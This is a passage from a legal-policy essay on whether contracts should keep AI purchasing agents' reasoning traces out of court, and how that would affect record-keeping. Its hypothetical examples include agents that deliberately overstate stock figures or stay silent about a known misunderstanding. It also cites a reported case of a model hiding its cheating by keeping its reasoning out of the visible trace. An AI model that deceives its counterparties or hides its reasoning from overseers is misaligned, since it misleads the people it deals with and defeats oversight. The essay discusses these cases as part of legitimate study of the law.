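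None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that starts using an AI recruitment system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid the logging rules for years.

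The Act does not state whether "events" include a model's reasoning. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which carries the new dates, still refers only to events and logs. The article's most detailed list covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system checked, what input produced a match and who verified the result, but the list does not require an explanation of why the system produced the match. For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, according to the aai-institute's *Record-keeping* guide.

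The natural reading is that a provider can satisfy Article 12 with a good provenance record. Even *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), which calls current practice inadequate, does not clearly argue for keeping reasoning traces. It reports that existing logs typically contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and AI systems, such as confusion about who was responsible for a decision, and that ordinary logs do not record these breakdowns. Better records of delegation and human supervision would fill much of that gap without any account of the model's reasoning.

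A stored trace might still fall under the retention rules in Articles 19 and 26, which cover logs that a high-risk system generates automatically. If a recruitment agent writes its reasoning into the same log as its actions, a regulator could argue that the employer must keep all of it for six months. The employer could reply that the Act means only logs of events. Until someone settles the point, an employer that follows the engineering advice to delete free-text reasoning within weeks takes a legal risk.

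Outsiders can also obtain these records. Article 26 obliges deployers to cooperate with the authorities that enforce the Act. Under the July amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documentation through the national market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider or deployer. A contract between the provider and the deployer would not affect the request.

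### People injured by products

Suppose the buyer builds the sensors into household heaters and sells them in the EU. One heater overheats and burns a customer, who signed no contract with the sensor supplier and never saw the exclusion clause.

The customer could use the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A directive works through national legislation, which some countries have been slow to pass. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having completed their legislation and twelve other countries as having draft laws.

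Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then produce relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions.

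The words "relevant evidence" are broad enough to include a reasoning trace, but in the heater case a trace may not add much. Even if the buyer's purchasing agent had noted in its trace that the sensors fail above 60°C, the data sheet would prove the same limit, and the customer does not need to show that anyone knew about it. So a court might decide that producing the full trace was unnecessary.

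Traces matter more when the agent itself is the defective product. The directive counts software as a product, so it could apply to a shopping agent that orders the wrong strength of a medicine and makes its user ill. The trace might show whether the agent misread the prescription or ignored a warning. The developer's terms of service could not limit or exclude its liability to the user, because Article 15 bars such terms against injured people.

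But the directive does not require anyone to create or keep a trace. A trace that the developer deleted a year before the claim is no longer at the developer's disposal. Injured people have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, with a general cut-off at ten years. Many records will therefore be gone before a claim is brought. A developer without records may find it hard to rebut a presumption of defect, which gives it some reason to keep them.

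If the burned customer's home insurer pays for the damage, it can bring the claim in the customer's place. The exclusion clause does not bind the insurer because it never bound the customer. However, if the heater manufacturer compensates the customer and then sues the sensor supplier under their contract, part (d) would apply to any argument about what the contract means, because both companies signed it.

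### American rules for brokers and employers

Some American rules require particular businesses to keep records even when no dispute has arisen. Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep communications about their business, both internal and with customers, for at least three years. The rule covers a message that an agent sends to a customer, but it is less clear that a trace counts as an internal communication if no person or other system received it.

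California's employment regulations are more likely to cover traces. Since October 2025, employers there have had to keep, for four years, the data that automated decision systems use or produce. If a recruitment agent's stored trace explains why it rejected an applicant, the trace is data that the system produced. An employer that stores no trace may have nothing of this kind to keep, because the rule requires employers to preserve data but does not require their systems to generate explanations.

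### Where an ordinary purchase falls

| Rule | Who must keep or produce records? | For how long? | Does it reach reasoning traces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 37(e) | Parties to a federal lawsuit, including one they should foresee | From when the lawsuit becomes foreseeable | Yes, if relevant and already stored |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually at least six months | Requires logs of events; may cover traces that the system logs automatically |
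| EU product liability directive | Defendants facing a plausible claim | No retention period; disclosure on a court's order | Yes, if relevant, proportionate and still available |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | At least three years for business communications | Unclear |
| California employment regulations | Employers that use automated decision systems | Four years | Probably, if stored |

The order for 10,000 sensors falls outside almost all of these rules. *Annex III* lists the AI Act's high-risk uses by area, including education, employment, credit and policing, but not business purchasing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the list is exhaustive and say, for example, that a system that assesses only companies' creditworthiness is not high-risk. The product liability directive would not help the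 buyer recover its $60,000, because it compensates people for injury and for damage to property or data, not companies for idle production.

A purchasing agent can still move into a regulated category if its deployer gives it more tasks. The draft guidelines treat freelancers and sole traders as natural persons, so a system designed to evaluate and select individual engineers for a project might count as a recruitment system. A sales agent that checks a consumer's credit before offering instalments might also be high-risk. The companies could not avoid this classification by dividing the work among several agents, because the guidelines treat linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

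Tax and accounting law will require both companies to keep the sensor order and the invoices, but these records do not include either agent's reasons for accepting the terms. In the United States, the duty to preserve an agent's reasoning trace normally begins only when a dispute becomes foreseeable. Until then, both companies can generally delete these traces or never store them.

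## Would exclusion lead companies to keep worse records?

Leubsdorf notes in *Evidence Law as a System of Incentives* that lawyers often assess rules of evidence from the viewpoint of a judge deciding what to admit at trial. By then, a company has already kept or deleted its agent's reasoning trace. An exclusion clause could also affect that earlier decision, because a company that expects no court to read a trace has different reasons for storing it.

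The company deploying the agent has to decide whether to keep the trace, how much of it to keep, and how much to spend on making it faithful. It controls storage directly, but faithfulness depends mostly on how the developer trained the model. The company can do little more than choose a model with informative traces, pay for the full text where a provider offers it, and rerun the agent to check its stated reasons.

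### When a trace is worth keeping

A simple model compares four amounts. The internal value of a trace is what the company saves by using it to find and fix faults in its agent. The defence value is what the company expects to save by showing the trace in disputes. Against these stand the cost of storing and securing the trace, and the liability the company expects from what the trace would reveal. The two litigation amounts allow for probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $300,000 counts as $30,000. The company keeps the trace if:

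internal value + defence value > cost + expected liability

The table compares two invented companies, with yearly amounts in thousands of dollars. The Distributor has a simple agent that seldom needs repair, and the agent's traces would usually support the company in a dispute. The Broker's agent bargains hard, so its traces are useful to engineers but embarrassing in court. For simplicity, both litigation amounts are set to zero under exclusion.

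| | Distributor | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Internal value | 15 | 30 |
| Defence value | 40 | 40 |
| Expected liability | 30 | 60 |
| Cost | 20 | 20 |
| Balance without exclusion | +5 (keep) | −10 (drop) |
| Balance with exclusion | −5 (drop) | +10 (keep) |

Excluding traces from court removes both the liability a company expects from them and their value in its defence, so its incentive to keep them changes by the first minus the second. Exclusion therefore encourages record-keeping by companies whose traces would mostly hurt them in court, and discourages it by companies whose traces would mostly clear them. An investigator might welcome that trade, since the damaging traces probably contain more evidence of misconduct.

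But Hoffman's clause would not reduce the litigation amounts to zero, because it has exceptions and outsiders can still make demands. If half of each litigation amount survives, the Distributor has 35 on each side (15 + 20 and 20 + 15) and the Broker has 50 (30 + 20 and 20 + 30), so neither gains or loses by keeping its traces. If more than half survives, the clause changes neither company's decision. Hoffman thinks courts seldom need to look behind a contract's words, which suggests that the clause would make little difference to what many companies store.

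However, the two amounts may not survive equally, because the fraud exception mentions proving fraud but not disproving it. If only the liability survived, the Broker would again delete its traces once that liability exceeded $10,000, a sixth of the original figure. The Distributor would delete its traces in any case.

Engineers mostly need a trace in the days or weeks after a deal, while contract disputes tend to start later. In the sensor case, the buyer first complained 42 days after the agents agreed on the order. Exclusion is therefore more likely to make companies delete traces sooner than to make them stop recording. A company that saw no use for old traces in court could delete them after a month, and they would be gone by the time a customer discovered a fraud in the third month.

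Courts can also make deletion expensive. *Liability for Uncertainty* (Porat and Stein, 1997) proposes shifting the burden of persuasion to a party whose fault has damaged the evidence, so that this party bears the risk of any remaining doubt. If the Broker expected a missing trace to cost it $15,000 under this rule, its balance without exclusion would move from −$10,000 to +$5,000, and it would keep its traces. However, the proposal requires fault, and routine deletion before a dispute may not involve any. An exclusion clause would also make the loss of a trace look less harmful.

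### Candid traces and harmless-looking ones

The same reasoning applies to how much of the record a company keeps. Nance, in *Missing Evidence*, takes it as uncontroversial that each side in a lawsuit has a strong incentive to filter its evidence and present only what helps its case. Lawyers disagree about whether discovery corrects for this, but it cannot recover material that was never stored. Agent software makes such early filtering easy. A company can keep the tool calls, which usually help to show that its agent did as instructed, and discard the free text, which might contain a damaging sentence. An exclusion clause gives the company less reason to discard the free text.

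Exclusion could reduce or increase spending on faithfulness. Suppose the Distributor could pay $8,000 a year for tests that compare its agent's stated reasons with its behaviour. The tests would be worth $3,000 to its engineers. By making the traces more believable in court, they would also add $12,000 to the defence value and $4,000 to expected liability. If courts can read the traces, buying the tests leaves the Distributor $3,000 better off. With complete exclusion, only the $3,000 benefit to its engineers would remain, so it would not buy them. For the Broker, better traces might add more to liability than to defence, so it might buy the tests only if courts could not use the results.

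A company can also spend money on making traces look innocent. Hoffman observes that incentives can push reasoning out of the visible trace, as happened in OpenAI's experiment with the cheating model. A developer whose customers kept losing lawsuits over their agents' traces would have a commercial reason to train for blander text or to give customers only a short summary. Excluding traces from court would remove part of that motive, which is probably the best safety argument for the clause. This is still a prediction, because nobody has shown that a developer has changed a model's traces for fear of contract litigation.

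Parchomovsky and Stein (2010), in *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior*, argue that this kind of distortion occurs in nearly every area of law. Courts can decide only on what they can observe and verify, so people try to create evidence that will help them win, even if doing so harms others. Doctors order unnecessary and sometimes harmful examinations to create a record of diligence. Owners of land or patents let a harmful activity continue so that they can prove more damage, and police sometimes let a crime go ahead to secure a conviction. Parchomovsky and Stein see no easy cure, but they argue that the extra evidence makes trials cheaper and more accurate, which sometimes outweighs the harm.

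Their examples mostly concern people who produce too much evidence, while critics of the clause worry that companies will produce too little. Their argument still implies that if courts admitted traces, companies would want agents that write "I have checked the delivery date carefully" whether or not the agents had checked it.

If contracts excluded traces, companies would still stage evidence, but they would do it in material that courts can read, such as the agents' messages to each other. For example, a supplier could instruct its agent to write "we both understand that quarter means our fiscal quarter" in the chat. This would be an improvement because the buyer's agent can read the message and object to it, whereas the buyer can't respond to a self-serving sentence in a private trace until the lawsuit.

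### Choosing not to know

A company may keep traces that nobody reads, and it is sometimes in a better legal position if its staff do not read them. Suppose that, in the sensor dispute with the false stock warranty, an employee had read the true figure in the trace and still let the order go out. The supplier could then owe the $44,000 above its damages cap. If a court already treated the agent's knowledge as the supplier's, the employee's reading would not add to what the supplier owed.

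The incentive not to know what the traces contain comes from the law of fraud and exists without any exclusion clause. Hoffman's exceptions for fraud and authority leave it in place. But the clause could make it easier to remain ignorant. A company that hopes to use its traces in court has to search them, and may discover problems as it does. If it can't use them in its defence, fewer people have a reason to open them.

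The main legal check is the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats some people who avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the company as though it had known that the fryer infringed a patent. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

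A manager who switches off an agent's error alerts after several customers complain about invented stock figures might meet both conditions. A company that has never stored traces because storage is expensive probably would not, since it has no particular fact in mind. Hoffman suggests that the deployer in a runaway purchasing case "may have actively avoided knowing" what its agent was agreeing to, and notes that the law on conscious ignorance developed around human sales clerks and their inattentive supervisors. A supervisor in the same shop can notice what a clerk is doing, but a deployer learns about its agent mainly through records it has chosen to create, so it can remain ignorant without doing anything that looks suspicious.

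### Google's deleted chats

American antitrust cases against Google provide detailed evidence of how a large company behaves when it expects others to read its records. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)* collects the court filings. From September 2008, Google turned history off by default for many internal chats and deleted those chats after 24 hours. The Justice Department, which sued Google over its search business in October 2020, says the deletions continued until 8 February 2023.

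The filings quote employees asking each other to turn history off before discussing sensitive subjects. One wrote, "We have history off so that we can speak (more) freely." The government also quoted an internal Google analysis that found sensitive discussion was more likely when history was off. The plaintiffs chose most of these passages to prove their case. Google replied that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve documents and had not intended to deprive anyone of evidence.

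Three federal judges criticised the practice, but only one imposed a penalty for it:

- In a lawsuit by the games company Epic, James Donato held a hearing with witnesses and found that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant chats, as the Northern District of California (2024) later recounted. Edelman, in *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, quotes Donato's remedy, an instruction that let the jury assume the lost chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic, and McKeown (2025), in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, upheld the verdict.
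- In the search case, Amit Mehta wrote in August 2024 of "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". Mehta imposed no sanction, because the ones the plaintiffs wanted would not have changed the court's view of Google's liability.
- In a case about advertising technology, Leonie Brinkema found a "systemic disregard" of the rules on preserving evidence that might well deserve a sanction. Tech Policy Press reported that Brinkema imposed none, because the evidence before the court was enough to find Google liable.

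The cases support the claim that exposure to litigation leads companies to keep fewer records. Mehta thought the training had worked, because the case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages found in earlier monopoly cases, such as the one against Microsoft. But Google still lost all three cases, at least in part, despite the missing chats. It is also still spending money on the dispute. Law360's *Google Says Publishers Can't Get 'Fake Privilege' Discovery* reports that Google is fighting publishers' request for more material on policies that allegedly hid evidence.

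The threat of a penalty also appears to have changed Google's conduct. According to the plaintiffs, seven days after the government announced it would seek sanctions, Google began saving chats by default for employees under a litigation hold. If that is right, the change was technically easy, and Google made it when deleting chats became risky.

Google's chats are an imperfect comparison for AI agents' records. People choose their words because they fear embarrassment or dismissal, and agents don't turn off their history to protect a career. But deletion may be easier with agents, because one administrator can apply a deletion rule to every agent in a company, while Google's practice depended on thousands of employees making their own choices about sensitive chats. The evidence also comes from three lawsuits about one company, with no comparison to a similar company whose chats were protected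 from discovery.

The cases also support an exclusion clause less than they first appear to. Google was worried about antitrust authorities and companies such as Epic, and a clause in its supply contracts would not have stopped either from using its records. If the Distributor's expected liability came entirely from outsiders, the clause would not reduce the $30,000 at all. If the clause also removed half of the $40,000 defence value, the Distributor's balance would fall from $5,000 to −$15,000. A company in this position would keep worse records because of the clause, and they would not be more candid as expected.

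### Accident reports that courts cannot use

People who think investigators learn more when their work is kept separate from lawsuits often use aviation as a model. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, no part of a National Transportation Safety Board report on an accident can be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident. The rule dates to at least 1958. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court in Washington state struck a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. The party using the report had argued that factual information from the Board's investigation was admissible. The law firm CSH Law advises that the Board's opinions on probable cause are inadmissible and that at most the factual portions can be admitted.

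The statute treats cockpit recordings differently, allowing a party to obtain one in discovery if the published transcript and other released material would not be enough for a fair trial and the party needs the recording to receive one. The court must then forbid anyone to use the recording outside the case, and if it admits the recording as evidence, it must do so under seal.

Hoffman's clause is almost the reverse of the aviation rule, which excludes an investigator's conclusions but lets the parties prove the same facts from the wreckage, maintenance files and witnesses. Part (d) of the clause excludes the original material. To make sure the evidence exists, federal law also requires airliners to carry recorders, and anyone who knowingly conceals or withholds part of a crashed civil aircraft without authority faces up to ten years in prison. Deployers of ordinary purchasing agents have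 no comparable duties. The good reputation of air accident investigation is therefore weak evidence that exclusion improves records, because exclusion is only one part of the system. The rule also covers every American accident, so there are no American accidents without it to use as a comparison.

Protected reporting by pilots is a closer parallel to the argument for exclusion. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The government responded by setting up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 so that pilots do not have to report to the agency that can suspend their licences. A pilot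 who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

The aviation reporting system protects pilots only if they file a report. Hoffman's clause protects a company that stores every trace and a company that stores none equally, so it gives no one an incentive to create a record. Pilots' reports also go to people whose job is to share the lessons, while an excluded trace stays on the deployer's server. The aviation system supports exclusion as a reward for disclosure, which is different from exclusion as a standard term between trading partners.

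### What happened when doctors could apologise

American hospitals combine an exclusion with a duty to keep records. When a treatment goes wrong, a committee of doctors may review it, and most states keep the committee's discussions out of malpractice lawsuits so that its members will be frank. The patient's chart remains available to the court, and hospitals in the federal Medicare programme must keep charts for at least five years. An agent's original trace is more like the chart than the committee's discussion, which is closest to an analysis that a company writes after an incident. Hoffman's clause does not distinguish between the trace and such an analysis. Because the committees' reviews are secret, it is hard for outsiders to check whether keeping them out of lawsuits makes doctors franker.

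There is better data on apology laws, because states adopted them at different times and researchers could compare the results. These laws stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) counts 39 states, plus the District of Columbia, with such a law. Legislators expected doctors to apologise more freely and patients who received an apology to be less likely to sue.

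McMichael and colleagues tested this with every malpractice claim against 90% of the doctors practising in one specialty across the country. The laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment among doctors who regularly performed surgery, but increased both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment among those who did not. McMichael and colleagues think this may be because surgical patients are more likely to be aware of the risks already, while an apology from another kind of doctor may be the first sign that anyone made a mistake. The patient cannot quote the apology in court but can look for other evidence.

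Insurance prices show a similar pattern. McMichael (2021), in *Insuring Apologies*, found that apology laws raised malpractice premiums by 10% to 16% in three specialties, adding about $5,000 a year for surgeons, $1,700 for internal medicine specialists and $7,200 for obstetricians.

This is statistically the strongest of the comparisons, but the researchers measured lawsuits, payments and premiums, not how candid doctors were or how well they kept their notes. Higher liability could even mean the laws worked as intended, if doctors did tell patients more. An apology also differs from a trace because the doctor deliberately gives it to the person who may sue.

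The studies do suggest that excluding a statement from court does not make it safe to share. Suppose the sensor supplier, relying on part (d), sends a customer its agent's trace to explain a late delivery. If the trace shows that the agent invented a stock figure, the customer can plead fraud and use the trace under exception (e)(i). A careful lawyer would advise the supplier not to send it. The supplier might keep a trace for its own engineers because of the clause, but the clause gives it much less reason to show the trace to anyone else.

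### What outsiders could no longer find out

If companies did keep fewer traces, investigators could still explain many incidents easily from provenance records and messages. They would struggle when the same outward behaviour had several possible causes.

Suppose the sensor supplier's agent closes 5,000 orders a year and overstates the stock in 2% of them. That affects 100 customers, each of whom sees one late delivery and may put it down to bad luck. Comparing the supplier's stock database with its order file would reveal all 100 errors. The traces might show that in 60 cases the agent confused two product codes, and that in the other 40 it read the correct figure and wrote a higher one after noting that a rival had goods available. The supplier could fix the confusion by cleaning up its catalogue. The other 40 overstatements would point to a tendency in the model, which other companies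 running that model would want to know about.

Losing the traces would hurt the supplier's own engineers first. They might correct the catalogue, see the errors fall by more than half and assume that the remaining errors had the same cause. Rerunning the agent could reveal the tendency if the model were still available and someone thought to test for it. The model's developer would depend on the supplier to report the problem. A customer would have even less evidence, only its own order and its agent's messages.

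A competition authority would face a similar difficulty if several suppliers' agents raised their prices on the same morning. American law generally lets a company match a rival's price on its own initiative but forbids an agreement to do so. Price records would show the timing, while a trace might show whether an agent was reacting to a published price or to a signal from another agent. The authority's power to demand traces would not help if the suppliers had deleted them months earlier.

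Outsiders also learn from lawsuits where to look for problems. The public knows how Google handled its chats largely because its opponents litigated the issue in open court. If the sensor case reached judgment under part (d), the judge would publish an opinion about the word "quarter" but would not mention that the buyer's agent had noticed the supplier's misunderstanding and kept quiet. Other suppliers negotiating with the same agent would get no warning. This loss is probably small for any one dispute, because most commercial cases settle, arbitration is usually private, and courts often seal sensitive documents. It could be larger across a market where many companies use the same few models, because a regulator or another buyer might first learn of a problem from a single published judgment.

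## Could a clause limit disputes without discouraging records?

A contract could keep most arguments about agents' reasoning out of court and still require both companies to store records of that reasoning. A drafter could do this by changing Hoffman's clause in five main ways, separately or together. No known contract applies any of these changes to agents' traces, so the drawbacks described here are predictions.

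### Excluding less and keeping more

The smallest change is to exclude traces only when they are offered as evidence of what a term means. The drafter would delete the broad waiver in part (c), so that a company could still use a trace to show a mistake. The drafter would also remove prompts and configurations from part (d). In exchange for the remaining exclusion, each company would promise to keep its agent's trace for a fixed period.

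One year would suit many sales as both the deadline for lawsuits and the period for keeping records. American sales law normally gives a buyer four years to sue for breach but lets the contract shorten this to one. Few ordinary claims would then outlast the records. Fraud claims might, because their time limits often start only when the victim discovers the lie. The companies' software could also pause deletion once a dispute began. An expired proposal on AI audit trails, posted with the IETF (an internet standards body), included a "legal hold" for this purpose.

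Each company would pay to store its own records. The main weakness is that a company could keep its promise and still have few details of the model's reasoning, because it had chosen a model whose provider returns only a short summary. Its trading partner might not find out until a dispute. The contract could name the kind of record each side must keep, but a small customer may be unable to insist on that.

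### Hashes and a neutral custodian

A company that keeps a trace can still edit it, but exchanging hashes would expose the edit. When the agents close a deal, each company's software would send the other company a hash of its stored trace and keep the trace private. The software could also hash each passage separately, adding random characters so that nobody could work out the text by guessing. A company could then disclose one passage and prove that it came from the original without revealing the rest.

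This costs almost nothing, but a matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the company computed the hash. The agent could have altered the trace before then, and an unaltered trace may still be unfaithful. The company could also delete the file, but it could no longer claim that no trace had ever existed.

A neutral custodian could prevent deletion by holding an encrypted copy. In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) raise a similar problem about contract terms. If two agents keep different records of a deal, it is unclear which is authoritative, so Fisher and McCormack want a record that neither party controls. David Fisher runs Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that serves the legal industry, and Bridget McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations. McCormack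 said on an AAA-ICDR podcast that the association already offers Integra's hashing service to parties after an arbitration.

Hashing traces would be a small extension of that service, but storing them would be a much larger one. The custodian would charge fees, and a single break-in could expose the negotiating positions of many competitors. If the custodian also provides arbitrators, it would have to keep them from seeing the files. A custodian therefore makes more sense for a large order than for a small consumer purchase.

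### Private inspection

A judge often cannot tell whether a trace is relevant without reading it, but letting the other company read it may reveal trade secrets. Under private inspection, only the judge or arbitrator reads the full traces, then releases just the passages relevant to the dispute. Courts already inspect some documents this way when one side claims they are privileged.

The companies pay for the reader's time in arbitration, while the public pays most of the cost in court. Without help from either side's lawyers, the reader could misunderstand the file. If the same person then decides the case, an irrelevant but damaging passage may influence the result. Companies in arbitration can appoint a separate reviewer to avoid this, but in court they can only ask for one.

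### Penalties for missing records

Damages are a poor remedy for a lost trace because nobody can prove what it would have shown. The contract could instead provide that the court or arbitrator will presume the trace would have supported the other side, unless the company that lost it proves otherwise. Unlike the presumption under Federal Rule 37(e), a contractual one could cover careless deletion and deletion before anyone expected a dispute. Porat and Stein's proposal requires fault, and deleting the trace would meet that requirement because it would breach the promise to keep records.

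A judge might not follow a presumption that the parties wrote into their contract. Relying on the companies' power to set their own liability would be safer. The contract could say that a company that loses a record also loses any cap on damages for the statement or action the record concerned.

These penalties would fall on careless companies, including small ones with poor systems. They could also encourage a company to demand old traces in the hope that one is missing. To discourage that, the contract could require some independent evidence of a fact before the presumption applies.

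### Access for regulators and safety investigators

A contract cannot override a regulator's statutory powers, so a term reserving access for public authorities mostly prevents misunderstandings. A similar term for people without such powers would make more difference. In the earlier example of an agent that overstated its stock, the model's developer would want the traces in which the agent had read the correct figure, but a confidentiality term might stop the supplier from sharing them. The contract could permit sharing, or require both companies to give their traces to a named safety organisation after a serious incident.

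A duty to share could discourage the deployer from creating reasoning records, because the deployer would pay to prepare the files and would risk an investigation. The safety organisation could promise to publish its findings without naming companies, but neither the organisation nor the contract could protect a company from prosecutors.

### What existing systems record

Businesses are already building systems that keep shared records of agents' transactions. These systems could store the hashes and signatures that an alternative clause needs, but they mainly record what the parties agreed, what they authorised and what the agents did.

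The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and Integra launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026, with contributors including Google and IBM. Under the protocol, a seller publishes a small file at a standard web address where agents can find its terms. The protocol requires only a link to those terms. Optional higher levels add a hash of the terms, the buyer's signed acceptance and a process for resolving disputes. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that the protocol proves what the agreement was but does not make the agreement enforceable.

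The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* gives an example of such a record. A purchasing agent proposes to commit its company to spending $25,000 a year. Company policy requires human approval above $10,000, so a person reviews the terms before the agent signs. Afterwards the parties hold the terms, the signed acceptance, the seller's receipt, details of the dispute process and the buyer's policy. The policy shows what the agent was allowed to do, but none of these documents explains why it chose this seller.

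This omission is deliberate. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* asks whether an agent can understand terms in any meaningful sense, and answers that the record "substitutes structural certainty for psychological inquiry". The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* also leaves out reasons. Its four questions cover who is behind an action, whom that person represents, what the parties agreed and what authority they gave. In the sensor dispute, the protocol would prove that the order required delivery "by the end of the quarter", which neither company denies.

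The Legal Context Protocol's storage arrangements would not suit reasoning traces either. Integra automatically saves public terms to a distributed file network, so a copy survives if the seller's website disappears. This is cheap because the files are small. The protocol intentionally does not preserve private terms this way, and a reasoning trace is at least as sensitive.

*When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, by Mastercard's chief digital officer (Fourez, 2026), describes Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. One signed layer identifies the user, a second contains the user's instructions and limits, and a third contains the agent's order and payment. Each participant sees only the parts it needs, a technique that would also be useful for disclosing single passages of a trace. Mastercard contributed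 the system to the standards work that the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can check the price and the shop. Product descriptions such as colour and size are only for information, so the record could not settle whether the agent bought a suitable racket. The specification leaves dispute resolution to others. According to the Legal Context Protocol's *Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent*, the record shows a dispute system whether the purchase fell within the user's limits.

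### Disputes that a proof can settle

Proof of what an agent did doesn't settle whether it did what the contract required. The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP) therefore divides disputes into two classes (Stone, 2026). Software resolves "cryptographic" disputes, such as a broken signature or a purchase outside the agent's authority. Arbitrators resolve "semantic" disputes, such as whether a product is fit for its purpose. Stone cites data from Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service, suggesting that about 40% of its cases depend on ambiguous specifications.

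ADRP tries to reduce semantic disputes by having the parties attach automated tests to the order. A delivery deadline written as "30 September 2026" would have prevented the sensor dispute. Hoffman also considers whether markets will make terms so machine-readable that ambiguity disappears. That should work well for dates and quantities, but a test for "suitable for the buyer's plant" is much harder to write.

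ADRP also limits disputes without excluding any evidence. The filing fee is 10% of the order's value, up to $1,000 for large orders, and a large buyer has fourteen days to complain. If nobody complains in time, the seller normally gets the money. These rules discourage weak claims and reduce the need for old records, but a buyer who discovers a lie in the third month is too late to use the process.

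Of the three systems, only ADRP clearly provides for records of an agent's reasoning. In Stone's worked example, a company asks its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland, meaning the city in Oregon, and the agent books one in Maine. The company submits signed records, including the agent's reasoning trace. The arbitrators find that the order never named a state, and they return $175 to the company and leave the seller $75. A court might well have let the seller keep the full $250, since the misunderstanding was between the company and its own agent.

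ADRP defines the bundle as an audit trail of actions and does not require a trace, so it would protect a trace that somebody chose to include but would not ensure that one existed. ADRP is also far from a standard. Stone posted the current version as an individual draft in September 2026, and it expires in March 2027 unless he renews it.

### A combined clause

The contract would have to supply the duty to keep traces, since none of these systems does. A short clause might read:

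1. Each party will keep its agent's instructions and action logs, and any reasoning trace it can obtain, for at least one year after delivery and until any dispute raised in that year ends. On signing the order, each party will send the other a hash of these records.
2. Neither party may use a reasoning trace, or an agent's later explanation, to prove what a term means. Either party may use these records for any other purpose, including to prove or disprove fraud, mistake or authority.
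3. If a term is ambiguous, either party may ask a neutral reviewer to read both traces privately. Despite paragraph 2, the reviewer will disclose any passage, with its context, in which an agent noted before acceptance what the other side probably meant. For this paragraph only, a party knows what its agent noted.
4. If a party carelessly or deliberately loses or alters one of these records, the tribunal will presume that it supported the other party on any fact of which that party has some other evidence, unless the first party proves otherwise. The first party also loses the benefit of any limit on its liability for a statement or action that the record concerned.
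5. Nothing in this contract prevents a party from giving its records to a public authority or, in confidence, to its model's developer or a safety investigator.

Paragraph 3 settles, for one purpose, whether an agent's knowledge counts as its deployer's. Companies may accept that in disputes about meaning, where either side could benefit. They would probably resist it in fraud claims, because an honest company could then be liable for lying if its agent made something up.

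### The sensor dispute under the two clauses

The table shows how much the buyer would probably recover. In the last three cases, the signed order contains the false warranty that 10,000 sensors were in stock, and the contract caps damages at $16,000.

| What happened | Hoffman's clause | Combined clause |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent assumed a different quarter | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| The buyer's agent guessed the supplier's meaning, and the buyer kept the trace | $60,000 | Nothing |
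| The buyer's agent guessed the supplier's meaning, and the buyer deleted the trace after 30 days | $60,000 | Nothing, if the supplier has other evidence |
| False warranty: the trace shows that the agent confused two products | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| False warranty: the trace shows that the agent ignored the correct figure, but no person knew | $16,000, or $60,000 if the agent's knowledge counts | The same |
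| False warranty: the supplier deleted the trace after 30 days | $16,000 | $60,000 |

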